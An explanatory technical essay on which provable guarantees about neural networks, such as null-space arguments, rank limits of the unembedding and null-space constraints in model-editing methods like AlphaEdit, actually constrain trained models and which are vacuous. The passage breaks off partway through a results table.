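# Which structural guarantees about neural networks are informative and which are vacuous

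## What a guarantee says, and when it is vacuous

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and anyone who has them can prove theorems about the function. A structural guarantee is a theorem about one network, or about every network of some kind, that follows from the weights or the architecture rather than from watching the network run. Two examples are "this direction has no effect on the next layer" and "the output moves at most L times as far as the input."

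Such theorems are appealing because a proof can cover every input, while a test covers only the inputs tried. But a theorem can be correct and still exclude nothing that a trained model might do. For example, every classifier has an accuracy of at least 0%, and even some long, difficult proofs about real networks establish little more than that.

### Layers, logits and a two-neuron example

The simplest kind of layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a second vector (the biases) and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The results are the layer's activations, one per neuron. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a stack of such layers. With ReLU the stack is piecewise linear, which means that as long as the same neurons stay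 positive, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

A network with two neurons is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong with a guarantee. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1), for x between −1 and 1.

Both neurons have an input weight of 1, their biases are 0 and −0.1, and the output layer subtracts the second activation from the first. There are three cases:

- If x is at most 0, both neurons give 0, so f(x) = 0.
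- If x lies between 0 and 0.1, the first neuron gives x and the second gives 0, so f(x) = x.
- If x is at least 0.1, then f(x) = x − (x − 0.1) = 0.1.

So the output covers exactly the range from 0 to 0.1. The slope is 0, then 1, then 0 again. The steepest slope, 1, is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. Because we know the range and the Lipschitz constant exactly, we can use f to test general bounding methods, some of which do surprisingly badly on it.

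Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with a vector for each one. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A transformer block consists of an attention part and a small MLP. The attention part moves information between positions. For each token, it computes positive weights, summing to 1, over that token and the earlier ones, then adds the weighted average of their transformed vectors to the token's residual stream. The MLP works on each position separately.

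Most models also apply layer normalization, which in its standard form subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Multiplying the input vector by 10 therefore changes the output almost not at all. A final matrix turns the residual stream into logits, which are scores for each possible output, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

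*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer with one attention layer, no MLP and no layer normalization. The model's logits are the sum of two terms, one that goes directly from the last token to the output and one that passes through attention. Proofs about transformers rely heavily on this additive structure.

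### The form of a guarantee

To state a guarantee in full one has to fix which networks it covers, which inputs, which property, and whether the property holds for every input or only on average. The worst-case form is

for every input x in D, the output M(x) has property R,

where M is the network and D is a set of inputs. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write the verification problem for language models this way and explain why brute force cannot settle it. If D is the set of all token strings up to some length, its size grows as the vocabulary size raised to that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^47 strings of just ten tokens. A verifier that treats the network as a black box must, in the worst case, query all of them, because the one string it skipped could be the one that fails. A feasible proof has to exploit some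 structure, either in the weights or in D.

A popular choice of D is a perturbation ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) describe the resulting robustness guarantee, which is that the network assigns the same class to every vector in the ball. No amount of testing could establish this, because the ball contains infinitely many vectors. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the ball.

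The average-case form, which Gross and colleagues use, is

E[score(y, M(x))] ≥ b,

where E stands for the average over inputs x and correct answers y from a stated distribution. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is a lower bound on accuracy. Such a guarantee tolerates failures as long as they are rare enough. For the two-neuron network, "f(x) is at most 0.1 for every x" is a worst-case statement, and "f(x) averages 0.0475 when x is uniform between −1 and 1" is an average-case one.

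It is easy to overlook which networks a theorem covers. It may cover one particular set of weights, every network of an architecture, or nearly all networks with random weights. Gross and colleagues combine the first two by proving that a formula is valid for all weights, then evaluating it on one model's weights to get the number b. Theorems also usually assume exact real numbers, while computers round at every step. Gross and colleagues state the two extra error bounds needed to account for this rounding, but leave proving them to future work.

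### Trivial values and the lesson from model checking

A guarantee is informative if it rules out some behaviour that, as far as we knew, the network could have had, and vacuous if it is true but rules out none. The trivial value of a guarantee is the value we could state without examining the network. For accuracy, this is 0 rather than the accuracy of random guessing, because a network that chooses among 64 answers can be wrong every time. Proving that it is right at least one time in 64 therefore rules out some possible behaviour.

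This matches an older idea in the philosophy of science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list precision among the virtues of an explanation. A precise explanation concentrates its predictions in a small part of the space of possible observations and so risks being wrong, which a vacuous guarantee does not. Under the definition, whether a guarantee is vacuous also depends on the question being asked. The theorem "f(x) is never negative" settles whether the two-neuron network can output a negative number, but has no bearing on whether the output ever exceeds 0.05.

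Engineers who verify hardware ran into the same problem in the 1990s. In model checking, a program determines whether a design satisfies a specification in formal logic. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the standard example, "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never receives a request satisfies this specification even if it cannot acknowledge anything. Gurfinkel and Chechik cite researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

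Under the classical definition, a specification is vacuous if it still holds no matter what replaces some part of it. A machine can check this. For example, in the specification "if a request occurs, an acknowledgment follows", one can replace "an acknowledgment follows" with "false". If the specification still holds, no request ever occurs.

Even under this definition, whether a specification counts as vacuous depends partly on which replacements are available. Gurfinkel and Chechik explain that adding new, unrelated variables to the model changes some specifications from vacuous to non-vacuous, because the richer language allows more replacements.

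According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checking is now standard in commercial model checkers, but nothing like it exists for the hand-written checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task. Similarly, readers of theorems about neural networks mostly have to work out by hand which part of a theorem could be replaced without loss.

### Five ways to be vacuous

A guarantee is most plainly vacuous when its bound is a trivial number. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers and are right 99.92% of the time on average. A few of the strategies yielded a lower bound on accuracy of about 0.0003%. Those proofs are valid, but a model that is almost always wrong could also satisfy the bound. Bounds on quantities with no maximum can be trivial too, such as a proved limit of 10^264 on how far a transformer can stretch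 the distance between two inputs. When statisticians call a bound "non-vacuous", they usually mean only that it avoids this numerical failure.

A theorem can also have premises that trained models do not meet. For example, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a method that computes the average output of a wide MLP without running it. The method beats random sampling both in theory and in experiments. But the result is for networks with random weights, as they are before training, and training makes the weights non-random. ARC acknowledges this and compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the goal.

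Sometimes nobody knows whether the premises hold. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with finitely many states, can reproduce a one-layer transformer exactly on all strings up to a chosen length. The premise is that a certain table of the model's outputs has a rank, or number of independent rows, equal to the automaton's number of states. Any finite table has some rank, so the premise is restrictive only if the rank is small; otherwise the automaton may be no simpler than the table. Agarwal and colleagues did not run their method on real transformers, because the table grows exponentially with string length. Until someone measures the rank for a trained model, the theorem may be vacuous in practice.

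Other statements hold equally for untrained networks. A model's output probabilities sum to 1 even if random numbers replace all the weights, so this theorem carries no information about what the model learned. Interpretability research has often run into the empirical version of this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparently significant brain responses. The paper does a similar test on BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. A simple classifier trained on this network's activations for 300 film review sentences still predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative at better than trivial accuracy.

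The remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and see whether the result changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of this kind for methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a classification, comparing each method's output on a trained network with its output on an untrained one of the same architecture. One can check a proof the same way, by replacing the trained weights with random ones and seeing whether the argument still gives the same number. An accuracy formula that is valid for all weights passes this check, since it gives a high bound for a good model and a low one for a random model. A theorem that fails the check can still be useful if the question was what the architecture permits rather than what training produced.

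A guarantee may instead concern the network's internals and have no proved link to its outputs. Suppose someone proves that a simple formula recovers the sentiment of a sentence from the activations at layer 6. If the later layers never use that information, the proof doesn't constrain the model's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed among the field's basic failure modes. It also describes the reverse case, in which researchers disabled a component and saw no change in behaviour because redundant pathways compensated. So a proof that one component cannot carry some information does not rule out that another carries it.

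Finally, a guarantee may cover only inputs that nobody will supply. This is a particular danger with text. Vectors near an image are also images, but most vectors near the one that represents a sentence correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues consider a chatbot that must recognize when a user asks whether it is human. One can verify that the network correctly classifies every vector in a small ball around such a question, but the ball may contain no other sentence, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover any other phrasing of the question. In their experiments, smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences.

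Casadio and colleagues got better results with boxes drawn around several rephrasings of the same question. These boxes were easier to verify and more likely to contain new phrasings. But a region large enough to be useful may also contain sentences with a different meaning. One of the machine-made rephrasings in their study asks whether someone enjoys having a conversation, not whether they are human. If its vector falls inside the verified region, the guarantee is still informative, but it shows that the network gets this sentence wrong, which is not what they wanted to prove.

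### What testing already gives

Suppose a guarantee avoids all five problems and shows that a model's accuracy is at least 70%. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what easier methods could have shown. The easiest is to run the model on random inputs and count the right answers, which works for any network, however large, and requires no understanding of it.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the precision of such a test. Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, states it for sums of bounded independent quantities. For n independent test questions, each scored 0 or 1, it becomes

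P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 and n to 10,000 gives ε = √(ln 200 / 20,000), or about 0.016. So 10,000 samples are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about 1.6 percentage points with 99% confidence. The formula does not depend on the model's size. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples, but with the same 10,000 samples, reducing the chance of a misleading result from one in a hundred to one in a million only widens the margin from 1.6 points to 2.7.

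A proof removes the remaining doubt, but for a claim about average accuracy this is a modest gain, and accepting a bound 30 points below the measured accuracy is a large sacrifice for it. Proofs are more useful where sampling is weak, as it is for rare failures. If a model passes all 10,000 tests, one can conclude with 99% confidence that it fails less often than about once in 2,200 inputs. A failure that occurs once in a million inputs would have had only a 1% chance of appearing in those tests.

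ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a more extreme example. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, catastrophes have a probability of 10^-18, and estimating that by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them. The independence has to come from the structure of the model, and without a proof of it the product is an estimate and not a guarantee.

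Random sampling can also miss the worst case, because an adversary doesn't have to draw inputs from the distribution that was sampled. In the two-neuron network, the slope is 1 only between 0 and 0.1, which is 5% of the input range, so someone who measures the slope at ten random points has about a 60% chance of finding a slope of 0 every time. More samples solve the problem here because there is only one input dimension and the steep part is fairly wide. In a network with thousands of input dimensions, the steep part can be a far smaller share of the input space, and the samples may never land in it.

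## Null-space arguments about what a layer can read

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and v is a vector that W sends to zero. Then

W(x + v) = Wx + Wv = Wx,

so adding v to the input changes nothing that the layer computes. The vectors with this property form the null space of W, which is easy to calculate from the weights. Unlike a perturbation ball, a null space has no edge. One can multiply v by a million and the output stays the same. Some methods for editing a model's weights rely on the same identity.

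"W does not respond to v" implies "v has no effect on the model" only if three conditions hold. Wv must be exactly zero, not just small. W must be the only part of the network that reads the vector. And there must be no nonlinearity between the vector and W, because otherwise W's input might not be x + v.

All three premises hold at the input of a simple image classifier, which first multiplies the pixels by a matrix. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, trained such a network on handwritten digits. The images have 784 pixels and the first layer has 32 neurons, so the first matrix must have a null space of at least 784 − 32 = 752 dimensions, and theirs had exactly 752. They took the null-space part of one image and added the part of a second image outside the null space, scaled down to 20%. The result looks like the first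 image to a person, but the network classified it with high confidence as the digit in the second.

This guarantee is clearly informative, since it covers infinitely many images and rules out any change in the output, even where the output should change. Part of it comes from the architecture alone, because any first layer with 32 neurons has a null space of at least 752 dimensions, and training only determines which directions that space contains.

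### Nearly zero is not zero

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the weight matrix of the output layer is the single row (1, −1), whose null space is the line through (1, 1). If both biases were 0, the two activations would be equal for every x, and the output would be exactly 0. With the actual biases of 0 and −0.1, the activations at x = 1 are

(1, 0.9) = 0.9 · (1, 1) + (0.1, 0).

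The output layer discards the first term and turns the second into 0.1, which is the largest output the network can produce. Yet the component of (1, 0.9) along (1, 1), which lies in the null space, has 99.9% of the vector's length. A vector can therefore lie almost wholly in a null space and still have the greatest possible effect. To bound the effect, we need absolute sizes. If W stretches v by a factor of at most σ, adding v moves the output by at most σ times the length of v. This bound is useful only if we know how long v can get.

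The singular value decomposition finds the directions that a matrix shrinks to almost nothing. It splits the input space into perpendicular directions and gives a stretching factor, or singular value, for each. Directions with a singular value of 0 span the null space, and those with singular values below a small cutoff, which the analyst chooses, span the effective null space.

### Confidence neurons

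In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the final matrix (the unembedding) turns a residual stream of 768 dimensions into logits for 50,257 tokens. Because it has more outputs than inputs, its shape doesn't force it to discard any direction of the residual stream. But Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that its singular values drop sharply to almost 0 at around the 755th of 768, so about a dozen directions have hardly any effect on the logits.

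Some neurons in the last MLP write almost exclusively to those directions. Stolfo and colleagues measure this with

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖,

where w is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active, and the columns of V₀ are the k directions with the smallest singular values. If ρ is 1, the neuron writes only to the effective null space. They set k to 12 for GPT-2 Small and to 40, about 1% of the width, for Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. Both models have neurons with ρ close to 1. By the null-space argument these neurons should be useless, but their weights are unusually large, and training pushes weights toward zero unless they reduce the model's errors.

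The argument fails because of the layer normalization just before the unembedding. LLaMA-2 uses a simplified version that divides the vector x by r(x), the root mean square of its entries. (It also applies learned scale factors, which we can merge into W.) The logits are then Wx / r(x), and if Wv = 0, adding v gives

W(x + v) / r(x + v) = [r(x) / r(x + v)] · Wx / r(x).

Adding v therefore multiplies every logit by the same positive factor. If v is at right angles to x and √3 times as long, the vector doubles in length and all the logits halve. For two tokens with logits of 4 and 0, the probability of the first falls from 98% to 88%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident. GPT-2's standard normalization also has a learned shift, which adds a fixed, token-specific amount to each logit, so adding v can occasionally change the order in GPT-2.

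To measure how much of a neuron's effect takes this route, Stolfo and colleagues replaced its activation with its average value and recorded the change in loss, the penalty for giving a low probability to the actual next token. They then repeated this with the normalization's divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the two results barely differed. For the confidence neurons (also called entropy neurons) in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA-2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, about 80% of the effect went through the divisor, compared with only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. When the divisor is fixed, the last MLP can affect the logits only through the linear route. Most of the effect in Pythia and Gemma therefore came from the small component that the unembedding does pick up, as in the two-neuron network.

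One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small seems to serve as a hedge against confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which the model predicts with high confidence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, the entropy of the output (how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens) fell by up to 70% during the repeat. On ordinary text, the neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but confident mistakes less severe.

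*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same neurons of this kind in base models and in their post-trained versions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate directions, and examined the directions aligned with the effective null space. Some had a much larger effect on entropy than random directions did, while others had almost none, so alignment with the effective null space was not enough to tell whether a direction affected entropy.

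### Removing layer normalization

If the null-space argument fails because of normalization, it should work in a model without normalization. This can be tested because Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the varying divisor in each normalization layer with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and trained the model a little more after each replacement. On a filtered collection of text, the resulting models had a loss only 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best version with normalization.

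In GPT-2 Medium they found the same three top confidence neurons before and after removing normalization. Fixing any one of these neurons at its average value raised the loss in the original model but did not change it in the model without normalization. A control model that kept its normalization but had the same amount of extra training showed a weaker effect than the original, so the training explains part of the decline, but the effect disappeared completely only in the model without normalization.

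The model without normalization was also more confident overall. Its average entropy was 2.53, about 12% lower than the original's 2.86. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the confidence neurons is not the only cause.

Their experiments also found the problem in attention heads, not just in a few odd neurons. Researchers often estimate a component's contribution to a logit by multiplying its output by the unembedding and treating the normalization divisor as fixed. For the attention heads of the original GPT-2 Small, this estimate was off by 49% of the true effect on average, compared with 0% without normalization.

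### Tokens that can never rank first

Counting dimensions also shows a limit on what the unembedding can output. GPT-2 Small's logit vector has 50,257 entries, but the unembedding matrix can only produce vectors in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions. Most combinations of logits are therefore impossible, whatever the input. This raises the question of whether there are tokens the model can never rank first.

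It can happen, as an example with four tokens and a width of 2 shows. Let the rows of the unembedding be A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (0, 0). For a final vector (h₁, h₂), the logits are

- h₁ for A,
- −h₁ + h₂ for B,
- −h₁ − h₂ for C,
- 0 for D.

D's logit is always 0, which equals half of A's logit plus a quarter each of B's and C's. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it, so D's logit never exceeds all three of the others. Geometrically, D lies inside the triangle ABC. If we move D to (0, 2), outside the triangle, each of the four tokens can have the highest logit for some input.

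In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) call tokens like D unargmaxable. They explain that with four tokens and two dimensions, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur, and that changing the weights changes which 12 but not how many. The architecture therefore determines the number of rankings that can occur, but whether a particular token can ever rank first depends on the weights.

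The statement "the logits have rank at most 768" is vacuous as a claim about which token a model can rank first, because the dimension count alone does not rule out any token. Any number of token vectors can lie on a circle, and a final vector that points at one of them gives that token the highest logit. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves the stronger result that, with suitable weights, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary.

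To learn more one has to examine the trained weights. A token t can rank first if some vector h satisfies

w_t · h + b_t > w_i · h + b_i for every other token i,

where w_i is the row of the unembedding for token i and b_i is its bias, if there is one. These inequalities are linear, so a standard method called linear programming can determine whether a solution exists. Grivas and colleagues first ran a quick search that settled most tokens and then used the exact method for the rest.

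Grivas and colleagues tested 150 models. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and Google's BERT, had an unargmaxable token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, all from one family of 32 models. The paper gives the total number of affected tokens as 427 in one place and 476 in another. Of these, 307 are single characters and only two are word stems, and nearly all are so rare that being unable to predict them would hardly harm translations. Wide models have so few unargmaxable tokens because in many dimensions a point seldom lies inside the convex hull of the others. For 10,000 random token vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect none above about 30 dimensions.

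If this test shows that no h exists, no text can make the token rank first, as long as the entries of h stay within the tested range of −100 to 100. If an h does exist, there may still be no text for which the earlier layers produce it. Even an unargmaxable token can appear in the output when the model samples from its probabilities instead of always choosing the top token.

### What the rank limit does exclude

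The limit matters more for whole probability distributions. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) considers a table of the true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the rank of this table exceeds the model's width by more than 1, the model gets the distribution wrong in at least one context, no matter how good its earlier layers are. The paper conjectured that the table for natural language has a high rank.

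Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, show that a model needs a width of at least 2k to represent every distribution spread evenly over k tokens. A width of 2k is enough if the earlier layers can produce any vector required. A model with a width of 768 could therefore make any set of 384 tokens equally likely, but not every set of 385. Few contexts call for an even spread over that many tokens. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random unembedding allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

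Some direct evidence also suggests that the rank limit is not what holds current models back. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) fitted logits of limited rank to measured next-token frequencies, and they matched those frequencies far better than even the largest trained models tested. Whether this would hold for a larger sample of contexts is still unknown.

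The same matrix restricts training more severely. The gradient at the logits can reach the earlier layers only through the transpose of the unembedding, which in GPT-2 Small has a null space of at least 50,257 − 768 = 49,489 dimensions. Because this step is linear, the null-space argument holds exactly, and the part of the gradient in that null space does not reach those layers.

Godey and Artzi found that the lost part of the gradient had 95–99% of the full gradient's length in five model families. A gradient pointing in a random direction would also lose about 99% of its length at GPT-2 Small's dimensions, so the measured share is roughly what we would expect from the dimensions alone. They also trained a model of width 576 on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent this language, but with the largest vocabularies the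 model failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried.

### Null-space claims that survive in a trained transformer

The assumption that only one component reads the activations holds at the unembedding, but rarely earlier in a transformer. Each attention head in GPT-2 Small reads the residual stream through three matrices with 64 rows each, so there are at least 768 − 192 = 576 dimensions it cannot read. But the layer has 12 heads, whose matrices have 2,304 rows in total, so in general at least one head can read any given direction. The MLP and later layers also read the same stream. A proof that one head cannot read v is still informative about that head, but v can still rescale everything else the head reads, because each layer normalizes its input.

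GPT-2's residual stream has at least one direction that no component can read. Adding the same number to all 768 entries has exactly no effect, because layer normalization subtracts the mean, and the shift leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Stolfo and colleagues remove this direction from the weights before analysing them. The guarantee also holds for untrained models, so it is not evidence of what GPT-2 learned. It does not hold for LLaMA-2, whose normalization does not subtract the mean.

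Normalization also constrains the logits exactly. It places the final vectors on a sphere, and the unembedding maps this sphere to a high-dimensional ellipse that contains all of the model's logits (*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, 2025). The ellipse's shape depends on the trained weights, so it can help identify which model produced a set of logits, but it does not rule out any particular token.

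A weaker form of the original claim holds for the unembedding itself. In a model like LLaMA-2, adding a vector v from the exact null space can make the output probabilities arbitrarily close to uniform, but it cannot change the order of the tokens. For the effective null spaces that trained models have, the order is preserved only while v is not too long. As v grows, normalization shrinks the original logits toward 0, and eventually the small remainder Wv determines which token ranks first.

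## Null-space guarantees for edits, steering and concept removal

The null-space argument starts from fixed weights and finds inputs that they map to zero. One can also start from a set of inputs and look for weight changes that leave the outputs on those inputs unchanged. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix K, and a change Δ to the weights W satisfies ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK. Methods for editing facts in a model, steering it and deleting concepts from its activations all use some version of this identity. Each comes with a correct theorem, but trained networks satisfy the premise in only some of these uses.

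### How AlphaEdit protects old knowledge

Model editing changes single facts in a language model, such as who runs a company, without retraining it. Many editing methods work on the second matrix W of an MLP, which writes to the residual stream, and treat it as a lookup table. The input to W is a vector k, called the key, which encodes a subject and a relation ("the capital of France"). The output v = Wk, called the value, encodes the answer ("Paris"). To change the answer, these methods solve for an update Δ that makes (W + Δ)k equal to a new value. But Δ can also change the values of other keys, since they pass through the same matrix. MEMIT, a standard method from 2022, penalizes changes to the values of old facts, so each edit is a compromise between storing the new fact and preserving the old ones.

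Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the penalty with a constraint:

1. Collect the keys for about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia at the layer in question. They form the columns of K₀, and their values are V₀ = WK₀.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keep those with an eigenvalue of 0. These are the directions at right angles to every key.
3. Place them side by side in a matrix U and set P = UUᵀ. This projector deletes the part of a vector that lies in the span of the keys, so PK₀ = 0.
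4. Choose Δ so that the update ΔP fits the new facts, with penalties on the size of ΔP and on changes to earlier edits. Add ΔP to W.

It follows that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + Δ(PK₀) = WK₀ = V₀,

however large Δ is. The result even covers more than the 100,000 keys, since any weighted sum of them also keeps its value.

The guarantee covers only keys in that span and only the output of one layer. A prompt sends one key per token into the layer. If K₀ contains the keys of only some tokens, an edit can change the outputs at the others, and attention in later layers can spread the change. Fang and colleagues describe their result as a proof that the model's output stays the same on questions about preserved knowledge, which is true only if the edit leaves the layer's output unchanged at every token of those questions.

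In their tests, after 2,000 edits to Meta's Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. With AlphaEdit, the model's scores on general language tasks held up through 3,000 edits. But on questions about related facts that should not have changed, the share on which it preferred the right answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Perhaps the keys for those questions lie outside the span of K₀, or perhaps PK₀ is not really zero.

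### A null space that contains only zero

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank. A key in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 entries, so 100,000 keys will span the whole space unless something confines them to a smaller one. No key then lies outside the span, which rules out the first explanation. But the only vector orthogonal to all the keys is zero, so P = 0 and the theorem permits only a zero update. Read literally, the guarantee is vacuous because it covers only a model that is left unedited.

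AlphaEdit gets around this with a cutoff. A footnote in the paper explains that eigenvalues are rarely exactly 0 and that the experiments discard only eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.01. Liu and colleagues give 0.02 as an example. So P projects onto an effective null space, and PK₀ is only approximately zero. A weaker theorem survives. If all the eigenvalues kept are at most ε, then

‖ΔPK₀‖ ≤ √ε · ‖ΔP‖,

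where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For ε = 0.02 the factor √ε is about 0.14. The inequality also holds for the sum of many updates made with the same P. The values of old facts can therefore drift in proportion to the total size of the edits, and the projector does nothing to limit that size.

Liu and colleagues call this drift knowledge leakage and measure it as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where Δ is the sum of all edits so far. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. MEMIT has no guarantee, but it penalizes leakage. AlphaEdit dropped that penalty because leakage was zero in theory.

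Protecting fewer inputs can leave a true null space. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same construction to medical image classifiers and protects 500 training images by default. Since 500 keys span at most 500 dimensions, any layer with more than 500 input dimensions has a true null space, though X-Edit also uses a cutoff. On four datasets, editing changed accuracy on unseen images by at most one percentage point. On two liver fibrosis grading tasks, accuracy fell by 5.7 and 4.3 points, while ordinary fine-tuning lost 56.7 points on the second. The theorem covers unseen images only if their keys lie in the span of the protected keys. Protecting more images reduced the damage but left less room for edits.

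### What the projector contributes

In the Llama 3 layer that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) plot in *FisherEdit*, only a few dozen directions had eigenvalues above the cutoff. The projector P removes those and keeps thousands of others, so it is almost the identity matrix. When they switched P off, the model learned the new fact, gave the new answer to paraphrased questions and kept related facts about as well as it did with P, over most of the range of penalty strengths they tried.

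The penalty on the size of ΔP, which Fang and colleagues had added to keep the calculation stable, did matter. With a penalty strength of 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the run and editing failed. With 0.001 or more, they stayed bounded. For strengths between 0.001 and 1, the average score on each of three models varied by at most 1.6 points. This is what the inequality above would suggest, because the projector only sets the factor √ε and the penalty keeps ‖ΔP‖ small.

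The projector may still help a little. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues used a plain size penalty with no projector, and the model preferred the right answer on 72.2% of questions about related facts, compared with 75.0% for AlphaEdit at the same nominal penalty strength. P removes only a few directions, but the old keys are largest along them.

Yang and colleagues tried lowering the default cutoff to bring PK₀ closer to zero. The model kept more of the related facts, but the success rate of the edits dropped sharply, because P now removed directions that also carried information the edits needed. By the full-rank argument, every edit fails at a cutoff of 0. Their own method, FisherEdit, drops the projector and penalizes changes to each weight according to its estimated importance for the model's predictions. It scored about one point higher than AlphaEdit on Llama 3, although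 it has no preservation theorem and relies on an approximation that is good for small updates.

### Repairs for long runs of edits

The original AlphaEdit experiments stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the high success rates at 2,000 edits and continued to 10,000. At 5,000, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48–49% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-J, an older open model, was back at 97.8% by 10,000 edits, but Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether it had really recovered. Llama 3 8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

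AlphaEdit also failed on Google's Gemma 2, where the success rate was 45% after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is the extra normalization that Gemma 2 applies to the MLP's output. This normalization disrupts the calculation of the update needed for a new fact. It cannot break the preservation theorem, because outputs that an edit leaves unchanged are also unchanged after normalization.

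In long runs of edits, a projector computed once from K₀ also fails to protect facts added later. History-aware methods, including AlphaEdit in its full form, therefore penalize changes to earlier edits. Liu and colleagues prove that this makes the total update smaller than when each fact is edited independently, provided that successive updates do not oppose each other. A smaller total update allows less leakage, which helps explain why protecting past edits also protects what the model learned in training. In one of their tests on Llama 3, the success rate after 2,000 edits was 0% without the history penalty and 95.6% with it.

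That benefit depends on which token the key is taken from. Editing methods usually use the last token of the subject, which differs from fact to fact. When Liu and colleagues instead used the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", the edits interfered with each other. Even with the history penalty, the success rate fell from 54.7% after 300 edits to 0% after 2,000.

Another remedy is to update the projector. In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) find the directions that each new batch of keys occupies within the current null space and remove them from P. They prove that, without any cutoff, P then sends to zero exactly the span of K₀ and all the edited keys. If K₀ has full rank, though, that span is the whole space from the start, so the exact theorem again permits no edits. With a cutoff, they prove a bound on how much P differs from the ideal projector.

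BetaEdit restores the penalty on K₀ that AlphaEdit dropped, and recomputes P every 1,000 edits so that it also covers the edited facts. The table shows the percentage of edits for which the new answer was the model's top choice. Liu and colleagues measured this on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts. All three methods used the history penalty.

| Method | Llama 3, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 | GPT-J, 300 edits | 5,000 | 10,000 |
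|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
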